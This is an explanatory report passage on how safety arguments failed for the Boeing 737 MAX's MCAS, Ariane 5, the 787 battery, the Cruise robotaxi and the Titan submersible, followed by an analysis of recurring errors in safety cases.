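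The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, gives two reasons why Boeing added MCAS. The rules do not allow the pitch controls to get lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like the previous generation, the 737 NG, that NG pilots would need no simulator training.

MCAS brought the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation board (NTSB), it acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and an angle-of-attack sensor read above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on their control wheels, but MCAS started again if the reading was still too high five seconds later.

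The aircraft had a sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not check it against the other.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

The version of MCAS that Boeing assessed in 2012 was meant for tight turns at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then revealed unacceptable behaviour near the stall at low speed as well, and in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to cover it. The new limit was 2.5 degrees at low speed, falling to 0.65 degrees at high speed.

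MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the change had a large effect on how much a slow reaction mattered.

| One activation of MCAS | 2012 limit | 2016 limit at low speed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum movement | 0.6° | 2.5° |
| Time to reach it | 2.2 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
| Movement after 4 seconds | 0.6° | 1.1° |
| Movement after 8 seconds | 0.6° | 2.2° |

Under the new limit, a pilot who took eight seconds to react faced twice as much movement as one who took four, whereas under the old limit both faced the same amount.

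Boeing reconsidered the hazard in 2016, but not thoroughly. According to KNKT, the company rated a false activation at low speed as less serious than one at high speed, and it kept the overall rating because the high-speed limit had hardly changed. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the system safety assessment went only as far as Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel found no documented safety analysis of Revision D or E.

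It is unclear whether anyone tested the full 2.5-degree movement in a simulator. According to a Boeing document cited in the factual part of the Indonesian report, pilots re-evaluated the hazard in the motion simulator, and the NTSB gives the same account. But the Indonesian report's analysis states that the simulated failures went only to 0.6 degrees. Even if Boeing did test the larger movement, it used the wrong scenario, for reasons related to the pilots.

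### How the rating limited the analysis

Aviation rules classify failures by their consequences. A "catastrophic" failure prevents continued safe flight and landing, and may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. A "major" failure significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, and may occur far more often. Boeing rated false activation of MCAS in normal flight as major.

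This rating meant that Boeing did not have to do two of the more thorough analyses. In the first, engineers work out what would happen if each part of a system failed. In the second, a fault tree, they start from the accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. KNKT thinks the first would have exposed the reliance on a single sensor.

The reasoning was close to circular. Boeing rated the failure as only major because it expected pilots to deal with it, and that rating meant nobody had to analyse in detail what the pilots would face.

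Boeing had a separate analysis of multiple failures across the whole aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, Boeing examined only the worst case, in which one sensor fails completely and the other gives false readings. Because that case was already catastrophic, Boeing saw no need to update the analysis when it added MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that false readings from a single sensor, a milder and more likely fault, had become much more dangerous without anyone noticing.

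The panel also questioned a calculation for a failure that Boeing had rated "hazardous", one grade below catastrophic. Such a failure must occur no more than once in 10 million hours. Boeing assumed a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope (its range of speeds and manoeuvres), so the system could fail up to 1,000 times more often and still meet the target. The panel considered the FAA guidance behind the one-in-1,000 figure to be for choosing flight tests, not for this kind of calculation.

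### The four-second pilot

Boeing made the same four assumptions about pilots for all its aircraft models. Pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and could counter it with the normal controls. Doing so would take no exceptional skill or strength. They would immediately trim away any heavy force on the control column. And they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised, including the one for a "runaway stabiliser", in which they cut the power to the trim motor.

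The figure for "immediately" came from FAA guidance for test flights. Test pilots who deliberately trigger a fault know it is coming, so under the guidance they wait before reacting, typically one second for recognition and three more for the response. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers had used this waiting time to predict that airline pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. In that time, MCAS would move the stabiliser by only about one degree, which Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome.

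The panel found no studies to support the three-second figure. It dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots had measured substantially longer response times, even for events the pilots were expecting.

Boeing also had a warning from its own simulator. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes a test in which one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". The safety assessment depended on every crew reacting in time, so it should have addressed this result, even though one slow response does not establish an average.

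The assumption also led Boeing to dismiss the danger of repeated activations. Its engineers and test pilots discussed them and decided that several were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to trim each time. But if a crew only partly corrects the first movement, the second adds to the uncorrected part. Investigators and Boeing tested repeated activations in a simulator in December 2018. South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reports that after two activations without a correction, the column was "too heavy" to move. It also gives the response time of both accident crews as about eight seconds.

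### What the simulator tests left out

To test a false activation, Boeing's engineers simply made the simulator's stabiliser move as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose dropping. They faced a single clear problem and dealt with it.

On the real aircraft, a false angle-of-attack reading set off other warnings as well as MCAS. The stick shaker, which warns of a stall by rattling the control column, went off as the aircraft left the ground. The captain's airspeed and altitude displays differed from the first officer's, and each mismatch had its own alert and checklist. MCAS began to act only when the crew retracted the flaps, and by then they were already trying to find out why they were getting a stall warning.

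The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how all these alerts together would affect the pilots. Boeing explained that it had wanted to test the response to a false activation, whatever the cause. Covering many causes with one test seems reasonable, but it works only if the pilots experience the same thing in each case.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review tried the simulator and found that it also did not reproduce the real forces on the hand wheel, which moves the stabiliser without electric power. In flight, this wheel gets harder to turn as the aircraft goes faster and further out of trim, so a crew that reacts late may find the backup difficult to use.

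### How a new function inherited an old approval

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in 2017 as an amendment to that certificate. The changed product rule allows this if the manufacturer shows that the parts it has changed, and the parts those changes affect, meet current requirements, with some exceptions. The manufacturer does not have to reassess the rest.

This avoids a lot of pointless work on parts such as an unchanged cargo door. But the angle-of-attack sensors were also unchanged, and MCAS did not affect them. The rule did not cover the sensors' effect on MCAS. A false reading on the NG was a nuisance that crews had to sort out, but on the MAX it could move the tail. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that assessments also cover whatever affects a change.

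The record of the older aircraft entered the argument in other ways:

- Boeing reused parts of the NG's safety analysis, including its assumptions about how crews respond to a false angle-of-attack reading, without formally checking that they still held.
- Its engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker based on the 767 already had a function of that name. The panel thought the differences were important enough to treat it as a novelty.
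- Boeing justified exceptions from newer rules, such as those for crew alerts, by the similarity to the NG and the risk of confusing NG pilots. Yet some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX.
- When the FAA worried that many small differences might add up to a need for more training, Boeing replied that there was no precedent for counting them together and that the guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this in January 2016.

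The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, but that the rule was inadequate. The rule's guidance on when a change is big enough to need a new certificate mainly covered large structural changes and left out changes to software or the crew's role.

### What the FAA knew about MCAS

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees, who act on the agency's behalf. Regulators in most countries do something similar, because they cannot employ enough specialists to check everything. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it was responsible for all of Boeing's airliners and had 45 people, of whom 24 were engineers.

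The FAA initially delegated approval of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing, and later delegated more. At first it kept approval of the safety documents related to MCAS, but it later delegated that too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made decisions for the FAA.

The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the more powerful MCAS, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). Boeing had not submitted certification documents about the change. It had described MCAS in pieces across several documents, many of them revisions of 737 NG paperwork. The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control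 system, report finds* says the FAA concentrated on matters it considered riskier, such as the larger engines and the landing gear.

Around the time of the redesign in early 2016, Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft pilots' manual. As a result, the FAA's training experts could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn. The assessment therefore relied on airline crews to correct the errors of a function that most had never heard of.

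The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. MCAS used the stabiliser in a way the regulations had not foreseen, to change how the controls felt rather than to trim the aircraft. If the FAA's specialists had understood this, they would likely have demanded a formal examination, which could have led to special conditions for a novel feature.

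### The months between the crashes

The first warning in service came a day before the Lion Air crash. On 28 October 2018 a different crew flew the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain switched off the trim motor, tried it again, and switched it off for good when the problem returned. The crew landed safely, but the captain's report mentioned neither the stick shaker nor the cut-out switches. The airline's safety department did not process the report until the next day because it arrived outside office hours.

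The crew of flight 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes before losing control.

In an emergency directive on 7 November, the FAA told pilots how to recognise the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. It instructed them to respond with the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the trim motor off for the rest of the flight. The airliners kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

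In December the FAA estimated that if MCAS stayed as it was, there would be about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, around 45 years. The certification target is fewer than one. The FAA still judged the risk acceptable for the months until the new software was ready, when relatively few of the eventual 4,800 aircraft would be flying. The House committee made the analysis public a year after it was done.

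The estimate assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to cope with a false activation. This was another guess about pilots, and the little evidence available suggested a higher rate. Two crews were known to have faced the fault, and one of them had crashed. If the true failure rate were one in 100, the chance of at least one crash in two such flights would be about 2%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a crash is what drew attention to the fault, and the directive should have made later crews more likely to cope. Still, it was a reason to doubt the figure and to ground the aircraft until someone had tested the assumption on ordinary pilots.

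On 10 March 2019 the Ethiopian crew apparently did what the directive emphasised and cut the power to the trim motor. However, they had not yet brought the aircraft back into trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The power seems to have been back on about half a minute before impact. The pilots made two brief trim inputs, and five seconds later MCAS put the aircraft into its final dive. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after many other countries had done so.

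The Joint Authorities Technical Review proposed that, after a fatal crash, the FAA tolerate only 10% to 25% of the risk it normally accepts while waiting for a fix. It also warned against relying on new procedures. After a Helios Airways 737 crashed in 2005, the FAA ordered crews to put on oxygen masks whenever the altitude horn sounded. An FAA inspector later watched a US crew hear the horn and leave their masks off.

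### Whom did the investigations blame?

The investigators largely agree about the technical failures but disagree about how much to blame the rules, the companies and the people who operated the aircraft.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose Democratic staff wrote the report, blamed management failures and a lack of transparency at Boeing, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by an FAA that had grown too close to the company. Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee took two crashes of a compliant aircraft as proof that the regulations were broken. The committee's leading Republicans thought the FAA had followed its process but relied on assumptions that it now had to re-evaluate, according to AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*. The international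 panel took a middle position, accepting delegation in principle provided that the regulator stays informed.

An advisory committee appointed by the transportation secretary was more favourable to the existing certification system. It doubted that certifying the MAX as a new type would have made the aircraft safer. This is plausible if the same engineers would have made the same assumptions about pilots, but a new certificate would at least have brought the sensors and crew alerts into the review.

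KNKT spread the responsibility more widely, attributing the accident to a combination of nine contributing factors, according to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019). A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, and the investigators could not confirm that Lion Air's maintenance contractor had tested it properly after installation. *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that the FAA revoked the repair shop's certificate on the day KNKT's report came out.

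These errors help explain the Lion Air crash, but they do little to excuse the design. On the Ethiopian aircraft, a different fault made one sensor read 59 degrees higher than the sensor on the other side, and MCAS reacted in the same way. Sensors on the outside of an aircraft will sometimes fail because of a bad repair, an electrical fault or a bird strike.

According to Koenig and Krisher in *Safety board*, Boeing had argued that pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. One crew managed this, but only worked out what was happening after MCAS had activated several times, and the design needed every crew to succeed. Boeing (2019) did not repeat the argument in its public response to the Indonesian report, and commended the investigators. The FAA agreed to all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations on certification and oversight.

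### Changes since the crashes

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020 with a redesigned MCAS, which compares both sensors and shuts off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and pilots can always counter its movement of the stabiliser with the column. The design no longer depends on pilots responding within four seconds, and they must also train for such failures in a simulator.

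The next month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical controls without a command from the crew. The FAA must review the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it can delegate approval of that feature. It also approves the employees whom manufacturers choose to act on the FAA's behalf. The act called for a changed product rule that requires each change to be evaluated as part of the whole aircraft, much as the international panel had recommended. Since regulators around the world share this rule, the FAA has had to work with them on the revision.

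Another provision barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 were not ready in time, and Congress exempted them. In return, Boeing must give the whole MAX family an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence a false stick-shaker warning. The deadlines depend on when the FAA certifies the MAX 10.

In August 2024 the FAA updated its main rule on system safety assessments. An advisory group had recommended changes to the rule in 2001, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had called the old guidance "geriatric".

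The criminal case against Boeing ended without a trial. In January 2021 the company agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them, Mark Forkner, but a jury acquitted him in 2022. After a panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had breached the settlement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The department then agreed to drop the prosecution in exchange for further payments and safety spending, and the judge dismissed the case in November 2025.

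Congress had also ordered an expert review of safety culture at Boeing. In February 2024 the reviewers reported a disconnect between senior managers and the rest of the workforce, and found that employees who raised concerns still had reason to fear retaliation. Two months later the FAA extended its rules on safety management systems from airlines to aircraft manufacturers. The rules require a company to look for hazards continuously and act on them. Existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply.

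## How did safety arguments for other new systems fail?

Boeing could have tested its assumption about pilots on ordinary airline crews before the 737 MAX carried passengers. It is less obvious how much anyone could have found out before four other failures, which involved a rocket, an aircraft battery, a driverless taxi and a submersible.

### Ariane 5 Flight 501

Ariane 5 was a new European rocket, but its navigation unit was practically the same as Ariane 4's, including the software. The unit measured the rocket's position and movement, and the main computer used these data to steer by swivelling the engine nozzles.

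The project's partners treated the unit as proven. They even kept its pre-launch alignment function, which Ariane 5 did not need. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the ground crew could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds. The crew had used this feature once, in 1989. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) suggests that the partners thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

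The argument depended on a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity staying small. The alignment function calculated this value and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables for which a conversion like this might fail, and protected four. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected to limit the computer's workload, because they believed that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the velocity value on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

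On 4 June 1996, about 37 seconds into the launch sequence of the first flight, the value exceeded the limit in the backup unit, which shut down. The active unit ran identical software and shut down a fraction of a second later. It then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the uncrewed rocket broke up and destroyed itself.

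Both units shut down because their specification required them to after any software error. The programme's engineers had planned for random hardware failures, where switching to a spare makes sense, but not for a systematic fault in both units.

The supplier had tested the unit in harsher environmental conditions than Ariane 5 would produce, but never with the new rocket's flight path. The partners had agreed to leave the flight path out of the unit's specification, so no test had to include it. Their simulations of the whole flight used a software model in place of the real unit. They had planned to use the real one, but changed their minds in 1992, partly because they considered it fully qualified.

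The Inquiry Board accepted the technical reasons but criticised the assumption that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. A ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. When investigators later ran the unit's software with data from the actual flight, it failed in the same way.

### The Boeing 787 battery

The 787 was the first large airliner with permanently installed rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. Each aircraft had two eight-cell batteries of the same model, made by the Japanese company GS Yuasa. One was the main battery, and the other started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. If a lithium-ion cell gets hot enough, its own chemical reactions heat it further, a process called thermal runaway.

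Boeing's safety assessment predicted that a battery cell would vent, or release gas, about once in 10 million flight hours. It also predicted that venting caused by an internal short circuit would produce smoke but no fire, and would not affect the other cells. Boeing thought only overcharging could cause a fire, and it designed strong protections against overcharging.

The predicted rate came from about 14,000 industrial cells that GS Yuasa had already sold, none of which had failed. This may have been enough operating time. The formula for failure-free operation requires about 240 million cell-hours to support the prediction for an eight-cell battery at 95% confidence, and 14,000 cells in continuous use would accumulate that in two years. But the prediction also depended on the industrial cells having worked under similar conditions, and NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014)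 notes that investigators found no documented analysis of whether they had. The industrial cells would not, for example, have gone through an aircraft's repeated changes of altitude.

The assumption that the other cells would be unaffected rested mainly on a single test. In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a prototype battery to cause a short circuit. The cell gave off smoke, and its neighbours got warmer but did not vent.

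On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. The passengers had left, but one firefighter suffered a minor burn. The aircraft was less than three weeks old and had flown 169 hours. Nine days later, the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed in flight, and the crew made an emergency landing. Regulators then grounded the 787.

The whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. At the predicted rate, the expected number of ventings in that time was

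52,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0052

Two had happened, which is about 385 times as many. If the prediction was correct, the chance of two or more was about one in 74,000. Two events are too few to measure the true rate accurately, but even the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is over 40 times the prediction. (If Boeing meant its figure for each battery separately, these multiples halve.)

Later nail tests show how much the 2006 result depended on the setup. In the aircraft, the metal battery case is grounded, or electrically connected to the airframe.

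| Nail test | Battery case | Temperature | Did other cells overheat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | Not grounded | Typical for a flight | No |
| Japanese investigators | Not grounded | 30°C | No |
| Japanese investigators | Grounded, with charger | 30°C | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | Grounded, with charger | 70°C | Yes |
| NTSB and the testing company UL | Not grounded | 70°C | Yes |

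The 70°C in the table was the battery's maximum operating temperature. Boeing had taken this limit from the nickel-cadmium batteries in its other aircraft, but the new cells began to heat themselves at about 62°C.

The NTSB found that Boeing's safety assessment of the battery did not explicitly state the assumption that thermal runaway would stay in one cell. Reviewers at Boeing and the FAA therefore had little chance to challenge it. The FAA's special conditions required a design that prevented uncontrolled heating, but none of the certification documents linked this requirement to a test of a cell in thermal runaway, and the FAA never asked for one.

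There had also been a warning in November 2006, when a development battery caught fire while a supplier was charging it. Investigators suspected that an internal short circuit had started the failure.

Boeing added insulation between the cells and put each battery in a sealed steel enclosure that vents to the outside of the aircraft. The safety argument no longer depends on a failure staying in one cell.

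### The Cruise robotaxi

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began driverless rides in San Francisco in 2021. Like Waymo, it tried to build a record of use in stages. The Robot Report lists the safeguards Cruise cited in public, including a safety management system and a review board of outside experts. Cruise's 2022 safety report described how a car would respond to its own faults. A minor fault could be left until the end of the day, but a car that completely lost its main driving system had to stop immediately.

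After some types of collision, the cars would also make an emergency stop and stay there. After others they would pull over, because a stationary car in traffic is a hazard. This was reasonable as long as the software could determine where the collision had occurred and whether it was safe to move.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crossing and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at about 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. It moved off again almost at once, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

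Cruise commissioned a technical review from the engineering firm Exponent and a legal review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and filed both with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent found that, just before the impact, the woman was lying so low that the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg. The software wrongly recorded a collision with the side of the car and responded by trying to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but because of an error in its map, the software did not accept the lane as a stopping place.

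Her legs were visible to one camera throughout, but the software did not identify them. The car stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

Reviewers disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent thought it might still have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car had several ways to avoid the impact. Exponent's figures seem to support the paper's view. The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the car did, and the car needed to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before its own impact. That left about two seconds to react, which is too short for many human drivers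 but probably long enough for a computer programmed to brake when someone is hit in the next lane.

Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told the authorities and found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. In meetings with officials that day, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but generally did not mention it. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

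The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no evidence that Cruise intended to mislead. However, in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

Cruise also shared information poorly within the company. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) says that the contractors who assisted the cars remotely seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, while Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. A staged introduction depends on such observations reaching the people who can stop it.

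Neither review assessed whether Cruise's wider safety argument was sound, because both excluded the company's general safety processes. Stanford CIS (2024) criticised the heavy redactions in Exponent's technical report and described the firm as known for working with defendants. The redactions cover most of the discussion of when and why a car should pull over, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the manoeuvre that dragged the woman.

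Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that 100% of them had the defect, as expected of a systematic fault. The company calculated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Insurance Journal (2023). By October 2023 its cars had driven just over five million miles. At those rates, they had about a 60% to 95% chance of driving that far without such a collision, so a clean record would have been weak evidence that the fault did not exist.

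### The Titan submersible

OceanGate, an American company, built *Titan* to take paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres down. Most crewed submersibles that go that deep have a spherical metal hull, but *Titan* had a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end. A cylinder has room for more people and carbon fibre is light, but engineers had little experience of how carbon fibre holds up under the pressure of repeated deep dives. Its layers can separate inside the wall, where nobody can see the damage.

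Operators of passenger submersibles usually ask an independent classification society to check the design, inspect the construction and witness tests. OceanGate chose not to, and argued publicly in 2019 that this process was too slow for innovative designs. It relied instead on a monitoring system that used acoustic sensors to detect breaking fibres and strain gauges to measure how the hull deformed. The company claimed that the system would warn the pilot early enough to return to the surface.

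OceanGate's safety argument depended on the hull giving a recognisable warning well before it failed. David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations, objected in 2018 that the warning might come only milliseconds before an implosion. The company fired him.

OceanGate found a crack in the first hull in 2019 and built a second one, which reached the *Titanic* about 13 times in 2021 and 2022. Even if every dive carried the same risk, 13 successes would give 95% confidence only that fewer than about one dive in five would end in disaster. Because the hull could lose strength with each dive, those successes were even weaker evidence that the next dive would be safe.

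In July 2022, people aboard heard a loud bang as *Titan* surfaced from its 80th dive. On later dives, the strain gauges showed that the hull was responding differently to pressure. OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, attributed the noise to the hull shifting in its frame, and the company kept diving. On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded on the way down, killing Rush and the four other people aboard.

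The US Coast Guard's investigation board reported in August 2025 that the loss of OceanGate's Titan submersible was preventable. It blamed inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection, along with a workplace culture that discouraged people from raising concerns. It also found that OceanGate should have analysed the monitoring data from 2022 and acted on them.

The NTSB reported in October 2025 that the hull had multiple defects and did not meet the necessary standards of strength and durability. OceanGate had not tested the hull enough to know this. The investigators concluded that its layers had probably begun to separate at the end of dive 80. They also concluded that the company should have taken *Titan* out of service, but its analysis of the sensor data was flawed.

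The sensors had therefore recorded a warning 11 months before the implosion, rather than milliseconds before it. This does not prove Lochridge wrong, because another hull might fail without any earlier sign. To rely on such a system, engineers would need to test several similar hulls until they fail, learn what the sensors show beforehand, and set a limit at which diving stops.

### Which failures could only use have revealed?

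A ground test would have exposed the Ariane 5 fault, but it is easier to name the right test after an accident. The Inquiry Board acknowledged that the programme's reviews had caught thousands of other problems and that software errors of this type are hard to spot.

A nail test on a 787 battery installed as in the aircraft would probably have shown that thermal runaway could spread. The failure rate was harder to predict from the design, but it was high enough to measure. Batteries vented twice in 52,000 flight hours. Each aircraft has two batteries, so this is about one venting for every 52,000 hours of battery operation. At that rate, if 100 batteries had run for three months under realistic conditions, about four would have failed. The conditions would have had to include heavy starting currents and cold. In NTSB's tests, one cell reached 157°C near a poor electrical joint during repeated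 simulated engine starts, and the battery's sensors did not detect it.

Probably no one at Cruise would have thought of the exact sequence of events in San Francisco, but the general hazard, a person under the car after a collision, was much easier to foresee. Tests with dummies lying on the road might have shown that the software could misjudge where it had hit someone. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* points out that either of two simple precautions would have prevented the dragging: keeping a safety driver in the car, or making it wait for a remote operator's approval before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. Only actual use could reliably show how often such collisions happen.

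OceanGate could have measured the strength and durability of *Titan*'s hull before taking passengers, and a classification society would have required it to. But OceanGate could find out when that particular hull would start to break apart only by using it.

In all four cases, analysis or testing could have revealed the basic danger, and engineers needed experience from use mainly to learn how often or when it would occur. Engineers can also design a system to stay safe when an assumption is wrong, which leaves them less to foresee. The 787's steel enclosure contains a battery fire whatever started it, and a taxi that stays still after hitting someone cannot drag them. A submersible near the *Titanic* has no such fallback if its hull collapses, so its builders have to establish the hull's strength before anyone boards.

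## Which errors recur, and does the safety case method invite them?

The Nimrod, the 737 MAX and the four systems just described had little in common technically, but the arguments for them went wrong in some of the same ways. Eight errors stand out:

- Safety presumed before the analysis: people already believe the system is safe, and treat the analysis as a way to write that belief down.
- Evidence from a different system or setting: the tests or service history are genuine, but the new conditions differ from the old ones in a way that matters.
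- Change without reanalysis: someone alters the system or its use, and nobody repeats the parts of the analysis that the change affects.
- An untested assumption about people: the argument needs operators to respond in a certain way, and nobody has checked that ordinary ones do.
- Safeguards with a common cause of failure: the argument counts several protections as independent although one event can defeat them all.
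- Hazards closed on paper: someone records a hazard as acceptable without evidence that it is under control.
- Warnings from use that change nothing: a failure or near miss contradicts the argument, but people explain it away, or repair the part and leave the argument as it was.
- Reviewers who depend on the reviewed: those who check the argument rely on its authors for information, or answer to them.

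| Error | Nimrod | MCAS | Ariane 5 | 787 battery | Cruise | *Titan* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety presumed | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | – | Partly |
| Evidence from elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Change without reanalysis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | – |
| Untested assumption about people | – | Yes | – | – | – | Partly |
| Common cause of failure | – | Partly | Yes | – | – | – |
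| Hazards closed on paper | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | – |
| Warnings that change nothing | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | – | Yes |
| Dependent reviewers | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | Partly | Yes |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. MCAS gets a "partly" for common cause because the false sensor reading that activated it also triggered the alerts that distracted the pilots, who were the safeguard. A dash means only that the investigators reported no such error. Cruise's column is nearly empty, but both reviews of its accident excluded the company's general safety processes.

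Using evidence from elsewhere is the most common error in the table, as expected for new systems. The assumption about people is clearly present only in the MCAS case, so these six cases alone are weak evidence that it recurs.

Other accidents suggest that the errors on this list are not limited to these six. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, worked on the investigations of the space shuttle *Columbia*, BP's Texas City refinery and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Her testimony on offshore drilling, MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, names several factors that major accidents share, including changes that bypass a company's own procedures, early warnings that nobody properly investigates, and a "paperwork culture" in which staff write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to bring it about. Haddon-Cave compared the Nimrod with *Columbia*,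 and Human Factors 101 lists 12 organisational causes that he found in both, including "success-engendered optimism".

Changes escape analysis partly because safety cases often don't state what they depend on. According to *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, many leave their assumptions and context implicit. An engineer who changes a part then has to investigate which claims the change affects.

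### The trouble with studying only failures

All six systems in the table failed, so the table alone can't show whether an error makes accidents more likely. If nine out of ten safety arguments, good and bad, contained a hazard closed only on paper, we would expect to find this error in five or six of any six accidents, even if it had nothing to do with them. To establish a link, someone would also have to count how often the error occurs in systems that never failed.

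Hindsight makes this worse. After an accident, investigators with time and legal powers go through every document, and such a search would turn up something embarrassing in almost any large project. A bad argument also does not prove that a system is dangerous, as a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list pointed out in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014).

For some errors, though, there is stronger evidence than a count of cases. Ariane 5's navigation software failed again when investigators fed it the real flight data, which links the accident directly to the untested flight path. Each error also weakens the safety argument even if no accident follows.

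### Fallacies in safety arguments that had not failed

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found eight public safety cases and chose three because people without specialist knowledge could follow them, not because they had failed. Two of the researchers then read each argument separately and marked every step they considered faulty.

| Safety case | First reader | Second reader | Different faults in total |
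|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Running European air traffic control as one system | 10 | 8 | 14 |

(The readers later agreed that one of the three marks on the Swiss case was a mistake.)

In the first case, the most common fault was irrelevant evidence. Four statements were meant to support the claim that the design of the pilots' training was valid, but three of them were only assertions that somebody had specified various aspects of the training. In the third case, the argument was that European airspace would be safe because each region would be safe, but this did not cover what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

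Errors of reasoning therefore also occur in safety cases for systems that do not crash. Three cases are far too few to estimate how often, and the two about air traffic were preliminary. The two readers agreed on only four of the 29 faults in the first case, so a single reviewer will probably miss many. Part of the disagreement arose because one reader stopped marking a flawed step that kept recurring.

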